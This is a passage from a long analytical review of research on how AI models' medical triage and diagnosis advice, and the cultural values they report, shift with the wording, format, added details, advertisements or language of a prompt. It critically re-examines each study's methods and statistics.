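MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate about clinic visits for female patients than for male ones. After the stated genders were swapped, the cases originally about women were still 5.5 points behind, although they now described men. Most of MedGemma's gap therefore seems to come from the cases rather than the stated gender. Most of the other gaps were not statistically significant.

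### Why the physicians' own loss is probably overstated

Part of the physicians' losses comes from the scoring rather than the edits. On the original version, each physician's answer counts towards the majority that defines the correct answer. On an altered version, the physicians' answers are compared with the majority from an earlier reading, usually by other people.

Suppose every physician is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A physician will agree with the majority of their own panel of three 91% of the time, but a new physician who reads the same text will agree with that majority only 88% of the time. We would therefore expect agreement to drop by about three points even if the edits had no effect, and by more if the disagreements were concentrated in a few hard cases.

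This could explain all of the physicians' loss from the gender edits and uncertain language, and much of their loss from colorful language. It does not affect the models, because their answers were not used to define the correct ones. The physicians' advantage in stability over GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen across all cases is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

### What happens when only stable cases are kept

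Because an edit may accidentally change the medical meaning of a message, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek). GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

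The way this comparison selects cases almost guarantees that the physicians look stable. Suppose the physicians' majority and a model each flip on 20 of 100 cases, independently of each other. Removing the 20 cases on which the physicians flipped leaves 80, with no flips by the physicians and about 16 by the model. Only the model then looks unstable, although both flipped equally often on the full set. Keeping only the cases on which GPT-4o did not flip would instead make GPT-4o look perfectly stable and the physicians unstable.

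A case was kept only if at least two of the three physicians gave the original answer after the edit, so physicians' answers could change only a little in the selected cases. The 0.8 points is therefore not a fair measure of how sensitive physicians are, and the comparison on all cases is the one to use.

The selected cases are still useful for studying the models. If a model changes its advice when most physicians don't, an accidental change in the message's meaning is a less likely explanation. One cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The uncertain version changed little more than "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and "Is this a side effect" to "Is this likely a side effect". The physicians wanted to see the patient and arrange a test or referral in both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations in the uncertain version.

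The researchers say that in most cases the models' losses were nearly as large after the selection as before. That is true of Qwen, whose loss from colorful language fell only from about 16 points to 15. But GPT-4o's loss fell from about 10 points to 5, so roughly half of its apparent instability disappeared.

The published percentages help explain why. When the messages were edited to use more colorful language, the physicians' majority answer on whether the patient should see a clinician changed for 26 of the 223 messages. GPT-4o agreed with the original majority on about 24 of these 26 before the edit and only about 7 after it. Since the answer is yes or no, GPT-4o must have changed its answer in the same direction as the physicians on most of them, but the scoring counted these changes as errors. So many shared changes are unlikely to be a coincidence, and they suggest that some of the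 edits altered more than the tone.

An unchanged majority answer doesn't prove that the edit preserved the case's meaning either. "See a clinician" covers everything from a routine appointment to an emergency department visit, so an edit could make a case more urgent without changing the answer. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

The two studies also found changes in opposite directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, edits moved advice towards less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and edits often made this worse. The studies tested different models, and the first used a small model to interpret full replies while the second asked directly for yes or no. Tests of newer models show that the answer format alone can change how urgent a model's advice appears.

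### An audit of ChatGPT Health

Most of these experiments send prompts straight to a model, without the instructions and safeguards of a finished product. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a finished product, ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026, and the researchers submitted their questions through its public website between 9 and 11 January. It then ran on a version of GPT-5-mini.

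The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as laboratory results, making 60 vignettes. They varied four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, an obstacle to care such as lack of transport, and a remark from family or friends. A typical remark was "My friend said it's nothing serious", but some raised false alarms. Each vignette was tested with every combination of the four details, giving 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home (A) to going to the emergency department now (D).

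Only the remark had a significant effect. In borderline cases, where physicians considered two neighbouring levels acceptable, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% without one. The shifts split almost evenly between more and less urgent advice, and nearly all the advice stayed within the acceptable range. In cases with one correct level, remarks did not significantly increase the number of patients whose advice was not urgent enough.

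Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the test could not rule out important effects. For race, the results were compatible with anything from 8 points less to 14 points more under-triage (advice that is less urgent than it should be) among Black patients. The team collected only one response per combination, so it could not measure sampling noise directly.

The audit also found that including laboratory results could change whether a banner offering crisis support appeared. When a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts and a possible method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses if the prompt had no test results and in none of 16 if it included normal ones. Normal blood tests do not make such thoughts less dangerous. The effect was reversed for another patient with suicidal thoughts, for whom the banner appeared 16 times out of 16 with test results and 7 times without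 them.

The audit's best-known figure is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. Those 64 responses cover only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The figure mostly reflects the asthma scenario, which described one patient in 32 ways and accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. In a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged an emergency.

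Newer chatbots also under-triage some urgent breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. The scenarios differed from those in the audit, so these rates can't show whether chatbots have improved since then.

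### The same emergencies in other formats

ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter, using only the information in the message, and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much those rules mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the audit's 60 vignettes to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health.

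A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording | Form of answer | Answers within accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
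| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

When the answer was a letter, the patient's style slightly improved accuracy. Of 720 answers, 45 changed (about 6%), 32 from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong. Some of these changes will be sampling noise.

The form of the answer mattered much more for the emergencies. Every under-triaged free-text answer in the patient's style was graded C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Yet the advice was typically to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test was high or the symptoms returned. The scale has no letter for that advice. A physician who reviewed a sample considered such answers safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

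In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. On a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 answers when choosing a letter and in all 25 when writing freely, while both Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the differences could come from the advice itself or from how it was scored. Even so, the results show that an under-triage rate measured in a single format is a poor guide to what a model would tell a patient.

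### When patients leave something out

All of these tests give the model a complete description of the case, but real patients often leave things out. In a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues studied members of the public using language models for medical help. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that people under-report their symptoms and misapply advice even when the system's guidance is correct.

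Neither of those failures means the model is unstable. Suppose two women have a bladder infection and a high fever, but only one mentions the fever. If the model tells her to see a doctor today and tells the other to wait, it is responding to different information, and both answers may be reasonable. If it tells both to see a doctor and one stays at home, the problem is how she understood or used the advice. The model is unstable if both women mention the fever and still get opposite advice.

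A researcher with transcripts of real conversations could separate these causes by resending a patient's exact words to the model, then rewording them, and then adding the missing symptom. A study that only compares patients' final decisions with the correct ones cannot separate them.

A model can also reduce the problem by asking for missing information. In the experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient, and 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient had not said. The test ended before the patient could reply. The researchers propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask questions and get the same facts before anyone scores its advice.

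## Adding irrelevant details, cultural cues or another language to a medical question

Patients sometimes mention things a doctor doesn't need to know, such as a hobby or where they were when the pain began. Researchers can imitate this by taking a case with a known diagnosis, keeping every medical fact, and adding text that should not change the answer.

A doctor should first confirm that the addition is irrelevant, because a detail such as fasting can matter a great deal for one patient and not at all for another. The researcher then needs to test the case with a neutral sentence of similar length, as well as running the usual repeat of the original case. Any extra text may affect a model's answers, as made-up words did in the test by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang.

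### Ten cases with irrelevant details

Subedi (2025), in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, wrote 52 cases covering 39 conditions and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o through their public chat pages in February 2025. The first test used four versions of each case, which differed in wording or in details such as age, sex and country. Each model answered every version three times, giving 624 answers per model. Neither model changed its diagnosis in any of the 52 cases, counting synonyms as the same diagnosis. That is far more stable than most results for reworded cases, but Subedi built the cases from clinical reference works and included test results, so many probably had an obvious answer.

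The second test added irrelevant details to ten of the 52 cases. Gemini changed its diagnosis in four of them and ChatGPT in three, which gives the published rates of 40% and 30%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69% for Gemini and from 11% to 60% for ChatGPT.

Each version ran only once, though the perfect agreement in the first test makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation. A bigger concern is that some of the details may have been relevant. A collection of vintage teacups is surely irrelevant, but a patient who worries more about missing a yoga class than about chest pain may have only mild pain, and one who calls high cholesterol a myth may well have left it untreated. Subedi describes a physician review for a later test but not for this one.

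That later test added details that should matter. Subedi turned two cases into nine versions, and ChatGPT changed its diagnosis in seven of them and Gemini in five. Two physicians rated five of ChatGPT's changes and six of Gemini's as appropriate. Gemini changed its diagnosis only five times, so the ratings presumably include versions in which the diagnosis stayed the same.

One of the rejected changes had the patient mention heavy lifting. Gemini then replaced its diagnosis of heart attack with back pain, despite the cardiac markers in the blood tests. Heavy lifting is relevant to back pain, but Gemini was wrong to give it more weight than the blood tests.

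### Extra text while the evidence is still arriving

Doctors rarely receive a whole case at once. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) split 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them to a model one at a time. After each finding, the model had to choose one of ten diagnoses or wait for more. Its first diagnosis was final, and it failed the case if it never chose one.

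The researchers then inserted text with no new medical information. The text repeated an earlier finding, paraphrased one, or added a clinically irrelevant detail, such as sunny weather. They counted a flip when the final diagnosis changed, or when the model gave a diagnosis in only one of the two runs. Flip rates ranged from 8.3% to 31.7% for five models alone, and from 1.1% to 3.8% for the models with a structured procedure called EVD-Harness. The table gives the average over the three kinds of insertion. Each cell shows the rate for the model alone, then the rate with the procedure.

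| Model | Flips | No diagnosis given | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.8%, 1.7% | 2.7%, 2.4% | 60.9%, 75.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.8%, 3.3% | 16.4%, 6.0% | 50.9%, 62.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.3%, 1.5% | 5.3%, 2.9% | 60.2%, 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2%, 1.2% | 39.3%, 1.3% | 42.9%, 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.0%, 3.3% | 59.8%, 8.4% | 34.2%, 85.3% |

The procedure relies on a reference collection prepared in advance. A language model reads published case reports, excluding those used in the test, and extracts the findings that tell easily confused diseases apart. Four steps then follow each new finding:

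1. A program adds the finding to a complete record and retrieves the reference pages that compare the possible diagnoses.
2. The model reads the record and the pages, then proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. If it proposes one, a second call to the model reviews the proposal in a separate conversation. The review must explain which findings favour this diagnosis over its rivals, quote them from the record, and name any missing information that could change the choice.
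4. A program checks that the quotations match the record word for word. It submits the diagnosis only if the review accepted it, found no important gap and supplied valid quotations. Otherwise the model waits for the next finding.

A remark about the weather still enters the record, but it is unlikely to survive as a quoted reason for a diagnosis.

It is less clear how many of the original flips the inserted text caused. Each model's flip rate was nearly the same for all three kinds of insertion. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 30.8%, 30.6% and 31.5%. Any extra turn might disturb the model, or its answers might vary this much without one. A flip rate for unchanged cases run twice would settle the question, but Feng and colleagues don't give one.

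The results also differ between experiments. On its own, Kimi-K2.6 gave a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 17.0% of cases in the first experiment and 49.6% in the comparison with the procedure. The paper does not explain the difference.

Many of the flips may also concern whether the model answered at all, since the two models with the highest flip rates were the ones that most often gave no diagnosis. In a trial on 200 cases, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the medical evidence but only its last two decisions to wait or answer. The share of cases without a diagnosis fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, even though the trial used no reference pages or review. Apparently, a model shown a long list of its own decisions to wait tends to keep waiting. Some of the procedure's stability may therefore come from its shorter history rather than from better medical reasoning.

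The review step seems to help mainly with deciding when to answer. On a set of ordinary multiple-choice questions, which present all the information at once, every model scored higher when given only the reference pages than when given both the pages and the review.

Changing the order of the findings had larger effects than inserting text. In an experiment with nine models, reordering changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes. But a model that answers early has seen different facts in the two orders, so it may have good reason to change its diagnosis. A better measure of instability is the rate in pairs of runs where the model waited for all the decisive evidence both times, which was between 3.6% and 20.6%.

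### An advertisement before the question

In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. *Ad-verse Effects*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November, tested whether drug advertisements change which drugs language models recommend. Its first author is Mahmud Omar of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. According to Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026), the researchers gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case appeared alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

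The increase varied widely between companies. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the study, reports an increase of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed no clear effect. In four combinations, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. Two models did this with dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. The study tested the versions available in February 2026, so newer ones may respond differently.

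The advertisements mostly shifted the choice among medically acceptable treatments, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would therefore not detect the effect. Readers could easily miss it too, because only 29.9% of sampled free-text answers mentioned the advertisement.

A labelled advertisement is less clearly irrelevant than a mention of a sunny day, because its claims about the drug might be true. But it contains nothing about the patient, and whether a company paid for it doesn't affect which drug suits them. The experiment put one advertisement inside one question, and the team did not study whether such answers change what doctors prescribe.

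### Whether the model can see its earlier answer

When someone updates a patient's record, hospital software may send the case to a model again, either in the same conversation or in a new one. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, tested whether that choice affects the answer, using GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 between March and May 2026. The models had to decide which of two patients should have priority for treatment, so the results concern the allocation of care, not diagnosis.

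Person A had an 85% chance of successful treatment, and Person B had an 82.5% chance in the version where their odds were closest. Success would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by quality of health). The model split its recommendation between them as probabilities. It then received the same case with one added contrast, such as "Person A is a younger adult. Person B is an older adult." Its first answer was in the model's context in only one of the two arrangements.

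The team compared the two arrangements for eight kinds of contrast in each of the four models. The effect of the added sentence differed significantly between arrangements in 16 of the 32 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. In 11 of the 16, the sentence moved the recommendation further towards Person B when the earlier answer was visible than when it was hidden. The other five showed the reverse, and four of them came from DeepSeek.

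With the earlier answer visible, the recommendations did not change significantly when the researchers sent the identical case again, added a sentence saying there was no new clinical information, or mentioned whether a case number was odd or even. They did change when Person B was a caregiver, was a parent or had a lower income, although the system instructions told the models to focus on clinical considerations. The patient's sex did not meaningfully change any model's recommendations.

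Gibson and colleagues suggest that when a question is repeated with a new sentence, a model treats the addition as a hint that it should affect the answer. Their wording experiment fits this explanation. Calling one patient "privileged" and the other "disadvantaged" had a stronger effect on most models than neutral descriptions of income, and charged wording about race had a stronger effect on all four models than neutral wording. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the software had re-sent the record automatically and see whether the shift disappeared.

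The patients differed by only half a quality-adjusted life year, which made the recommendation easy to change. When the gap was five years, the added sentences no longer had a meaningful effect. Some people would argue that a caregiver should have priority when patients are nearly tied. That could justify a shift towards the caregiver, but the shift shouldn't depend on whether the software kept the old conversation open.

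### Cultural identifiers and cultural context

A reference to a patient's culture can be an identifier, which names the group ("a 31-year-old Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city"), or context, which describes a situation ("the symptoms started during evening prayer at a mosque"). Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) tested the two separately in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*.

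A model could respond to identifiers and context for different reasons. An identifier may lead it to assume that a disease is common in the group, while context may suggest something that happened to the patient, such as an unusual meal, a fast or a long period of kneeling. To prevent the first kind of response, a hospital could remove religion from a record before sending it to a model, but removing the circumstances in which the symptoms began would remove part of the medical history.

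The researchers took 150 questions from MedQA, the collection of licensing questions that Alkaeed and colleagues also used. A language model rewrote each question for Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians. For each group, one version added an identifier, one added context and one added both, which made 1,350 altered questions. Another 150 added a neutral sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing identification. A clinician reviewed each altered question and confirmed that the correct answer had not changed.

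The table shows how much accuracy changed from the original questions, in percentage points, when the models answered with only a letter. The figures are averages over the three groups, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Neutral sentence | Identifier | Context | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −5.8 |
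| MedGemma-27B | 72.0% | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | −4.0 | −4.7 | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.0% | −1.3 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −4.0 |

One question accounts for 0.7 points of accuracy, so most effects of a single cue amount to a few questions. For GPT-5.2 and Llama, the neutral sentence about the relative lowered accuracy about as much as an identifier or cultural context did. Only the two cues together lowered every model's accuracy more than the neutral sentence did. The extra loss ranged from 2.7 points for Llama and MedGemma-4B to 7.1 points for DeepSeek-R1.

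Using both cues also adds more text than the neutral sentence does, which could explain part of the extra loss. For four of the five models, the loss from both cues was within two points of the sum of the separate losses, as you would expect if each edit added its own small disturbance. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which did slightly better with either cue alone but lost 5.8 points with both. Neither cue can explain that loss by itself, and a test that used only the combined version would have suggested that both were harmful.

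Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri conclude that models are more sensitive to identifiers than to context, and that for most models an identifier alone does about as much harm as both cues together. The accuracies support the first claim only weakly and contradict the second for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The flip rates support neither claim, though they come from a second run in which the models wrote a short explanation before answering. Averaged over the groups, Llama changed 24% of its answers after an identifier, 23% after context and 31% after both. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 3%, 3% and 8%.

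In that second run, single cues lowered accuracy little or not at all for most models, and both cues together lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points. The neutral control looks suspicious, however. Four of the five models, including Llama, did not change any answers when the neutral sentence was added. In the first run, the same sentence had lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 points, which requires at least six changed answers. If the sentence failed to reach the models in the second run, the flip rates have no usable baseline.

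The researchers also had GPT-5.2 search the explanations for reasoning that referred to culture. When the question included an identifier, 35 of GPT-5.2's own explanations contained such reasoning, and 18 of those led to a wrong answer. It made only about 36 errors in all 441 answers in that condition, so errors were much more common when it reasoned about culture. Some explanations assumed that a disease was more common in the group, or guessed at a diet that the question didn't mention. This is good evidence that reasoning about culture is linked to errors, but weaker evidence that it causes them, because a model may use such clues when it can't work out the answer.

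The same analysis can't be right for DeepSeek-R1. It lists 193 wrong answers after an identifier, but the published accuracies allow only 28.

The results of the paper's statistical test are also hard to accept. The p-values are below 10⁻¹⁴ for every model and kind of cue, yet MedGemma-4B's accuracy on the context versions never differed from the original by more than two questions out of 150, and comparing those accuracies with the same test can't produce a p-value much below 0.2. The paper's bootstrapped intervals are more believable, and they show significant losses from the combined cues only for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma-4B. So the paper offers reasonable evidence that adding several cultural details at once can lower a model's accuracy by a few points, but not that naming a patient's group can do so on its own.

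### The same health question in four languages

The language of a question can also suggest where a patient comes from. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, January 2025), an early comparison, put 426 health questions to ChatGPT-4o, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Command R+ in English, German, Turkish and Chinese, at temperature 0. All four models are now well out of date.

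GPT-4o divided each answer into five parts, such as the direct answer, the evidence and the advice for individual circumstances, and checked whether each part matched the English version. The share of direct answers that were inconsistent ranged from 14.6% (ChatGPT-4o in German) to 37.6% (Command R+ in Chinese). For the advice for individual circumstances, the range was 60% to 86%.

These rates include omissions as well as contradictions. Turkish answers often left parts out, and if one omitted the evidence that the English answer gave, that part counted as inconsistent. Other answers contradicted each other. One English answer described glacier milk powder as unproven against hangovers, while the Turkish answer recommended it. In another pair, moderate coffee drinking meant three or four cups a day in English and one or two in Chinese.

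Some of the differences between languages may come from poor translation. Google Translate produced the Turkish and Chinese questions, and native speakers found only 84% of the sampled Turkish translations satisfactory, compared with 98% of the Chinese ones. Schlicht and colleagues also did not compare two English phrasings of the same question, so we can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from changing the language and how much would come from any rewording.

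The team also did not check which answers were correct, partly because treatment can differ between countries, as with the osteoporosis guidelines that Bui and colleagues describe. It is harder to defend answers that give different numbers of cups of coffee.

### When background should change the advice

A patient's background should change medical advice when it affects how likely a disease is, how safe a treatment is, or what the patient can do. For example, Southeast Asian ancestry is a reason to order a genetic test before prescribing the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, because a gene variant more common in that region raises the risk of a severe skin reaction. The same ancestry should not change the diagnosis of a broken wrist. Fasting during Ramadan matters when advising a patient who takes insulin, but probably not when advising one with an ear infection.

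A detail may be relevant to treatment but not to diagnosis. A homeless patient may need a different plan for storing medicine or returning for a check-up, but being homeless does not justify more invasive tests for the same symptoms. Yet Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri cite an analysis of more than 1.7 million emergency recommendations in which models ordered invasive tests more often for patients described as homeless, Black or LGBTQIA+, without a clear medical reason. Tests of model consistency should therefore include separate questions about diagnosis and treatment.

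The tester should also define what counts as an error before any model answers. For each combination of case and detail, several clinicians could judge whether the detail should leave the answer unchanged, should change it in a particular way, or is open to dispute. The tester would then exclude the disputed combinations and report two error rates: how often a model changed its answer when it should not have, and how often it failed to change its answer when it should have. *MedEinst* already measures the second kind of error for changes in the medical evidence, and the same approach would work for cultural details.

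When an identifier is only a clue to a medical fact, a tester can add the fact itself to the prompt. For example, ancestry matters to the carbamazepine decision because it affects how likely the patient is to carry the gene variant. Once the record contains the patient's genetic result, ancestry should make no further difference to that risk. If the model's advice still changes with the identifier, the cause is probably a stereotype or a sensitivity to extra text. Testing a neutral sentence of the same length can help show which.

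## How survey wording and format change the cultural values a model reports

Questions about values have no answer key, so researchers usually compare a model's answers with people's. They give the model a survey that people in many countries have already taken and calculate which country's average answers are closest to the model's. This closeness is called cultural alignment. A claim that a model shares one country's values depends on the model giving stable answers, because a different survey layout might have put it closer to another country.

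Many of these studies use the Values Survey Module, a set of 24 questions by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede and a colleague. The answers produce scores on six dimensions:

- power distance: how far people accept that power is unequal
- individualism versus collectivism: whether people put themselves or their group first
- masculinity versus femininity: whether a society prizes competition or cooperation and quality of life
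- uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable people are with unpredictable situations
- long-term versus short-term orientation: whether people look to future rewards or to tradition and the present
- indulgence versus restraint: how freely people pursue enjoyment

Hofstede meant these scores for comparing groups, not individuals. Another common source, Global Opinion QA, combines questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

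*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this kind of research: that the values a model reports are stable when survey wording and format change, that a model's alignment with a culture on some values predicts its alignment on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a chosen country. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. Unless noted below, results are averages over three runs at temperature 0.

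### Reversing the options in a survey

For the stability test, the team took 180 questions from Global Opinion QA that had four ordered options and complete data for 15 countries. They varied the order of the options, so that option 1 could be "Very important" and option 4 "Not at all important", or the reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with the number of its choice or the full text. Neither change affects the meaning of the question.

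All five models changed their answers significantly. The average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same data. Khan and colleagues conclude that trivial format changes often matter more than real differences between national populations.

The benchmark of 0.114 is about a third of the distance between adjacent answer options, which are 0.333 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that moved one option in the same direction on 34% of the questions would reach it. The benchmark is small because national averages lie close together, since each one combines the answers of many people who disagree. It is still a sensible comparison here, because a shift of that size could easily change which country a model appears to resemble. It can't show that models are less stable than people, because no people took both versions of the survey, and the order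 of options affects human respondents too.

The measure of the shift is less straightforward. Khan and colleagues call it the weighted mean difference and define it as follows:

weighted mean difference = |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average answers in the two formats, and w₁ and w₂ are each format's share of all the answers. The paper also describes the result as the plain difference between the two averages, but the formula gives a different number. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.5 and the groups are equal in size, each weight is 0.5 and the result is 0.1, half the real difference. With unequal groups, the result can be nonzero even when the averages are the same. If one format has 200 answers, the other has 100, and both average 0.6, the result is 0.2.

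In the survey test, both formats cover the same questions, so the groups should be about equal. If the team used the printed formula, the real shifts were twice as large as the published ones. If they used the plain difference, a shift of 0.114 is close to the typical gap between two random countries, about 0.13 if the countries follow a bell curve. Either way, the conclusion that format matters about as much as nationality holds.

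### Choosing between cover letters

Survey questions address values directly, so the team also tested whether values affect decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in two opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping the content and length the same. They made 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions and asked the five models which letters they preferred.

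They then varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each one separately, the number of points on the scale (four, five or six), the role the prompt assigned (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach), and whether the prompt asked for reasoning. The table gives the size of each effect, with an asterisk where the p-value was below 0.01. The scale and role columns use a different measure, the standard deviation of the averages, so they are not directly comparable with the other two.

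| Dimension | Compared or rated separately | Scale | Role | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

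Asking for reasoning had the largest effects, but in that column an effect of 0.298 was not significant even though a smaller one, 0.283, was significant at the 0.001 level. Unequal groups could explain this, because they would make the formula produce a sizeable number by chance on any dimension where the average rating is far from zero.

It is also unclear whether the models reasoned before choosing a rating. The prompt told them to give their reasons first, but the reply template put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have chosen a rating and then justified it.

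Khan and colleagues treat the three roles as interchangeable for judging a letter, but the hiring manager in the prompt works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", and the other two roles have no such employer. A preference for long-term thinking would be reasonable in that role, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. Changing the scale is a clearer test of instability, and it had much smaller effects.

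### Predicting some values from others

To test the second assumption, the team used an algorithm to group the 65 countries with complete Hofstede data by their scores on all six dimensions. They then repeated the grouping with every possible smaller set of dimensions and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well each new grouping matched the original. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

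The researchers did this for the human data and for answers from models told to play a typical person from each country. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance for both. With more dimensions it rose above 0.8, but this is partly a result of the method, since a set of five dimensions contains five of the six scores in the full set it is compared with.

This is good evidence against judging a model's whole cultural outlook from a few values. The same pattern appears in the human data, so it is not a flaw specific to models. Because Hofstede's six dimensions are only partly correlated across countries, one or two of them are not enough to recover the grouping based on all six.

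In the human data, indulgence reinforced the groupings most and masculinity disturbed them most. In the models' data, uncertainty avoidance reinforced them most and long-term orientation disturbed them most. This difference is hard to interpret because each model played only 13 of the 65 countries, so some apparent differences between countries may be differences between models, such as Claude and Llama.

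### Asking a model to answer as someone from a country

The third test used the same 180 survey questions and 15 countries. In one version, a short prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to answer convincingly enough to pass to readers as a typical person from there. In the other, a program called DSPy searched for a better prompt, using half of the questions and the human answers to them as examples.

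The researchers treated each set of 180 answers as a point in space and measured the distances between points:

steering ratio = average distance between models and countries ÷ average distance between countries

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models were as close to the countries as the countries were to each other. The ratio was 6.14 with the short prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38, respectively. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from any other country are a better guide to a population's views than a model answering as one of its members.

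The fairness of that comparison depends on whether the model should imitate a national average or an individual citizen. If half a population finds religion very important and half finds it not important at all, the average falls in the middle, which is nobody's view. A real citizen would also be some distance from their country's average.

If 0.114 is the standard deviation between countries on a typical question, two countries differ by about 0.16 (0.114 × √2). If we assume that individuals within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3, slightly less than one step on the scale, a citizen answering alone would have a ratio of about 1.9 (0.3 ÷ 0.16). By this rough measure, the models with the optimised prompt were about as close to the countries as an ordinary citizen would be.

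That is only a partial excuse, because the prompt asked for a typical person. A model that had accurate national averages and always chose the nearest option would usually miss by about 0.1, a ratio of around 0.6. A better test would collect many answers per country and compare their spread with that of the human answers. This would also show whether a model gives everyone in a country the same opinion.

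The 6.14 is harder to accept. A model that picked its answers at random would get a ratio between 2 and 4, depending on exactly what the 0.114 measures. To reach 6, the models would have to repeatedly choose answers on the wrong side of the scale; exaggerating a country's views would probably not be enough. Such a figure could arise if the answer options ran in opposite directions in the human data and the prompts, so the 1.94 seems the safer result.

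### Does GPT-4o value some lives more than others?

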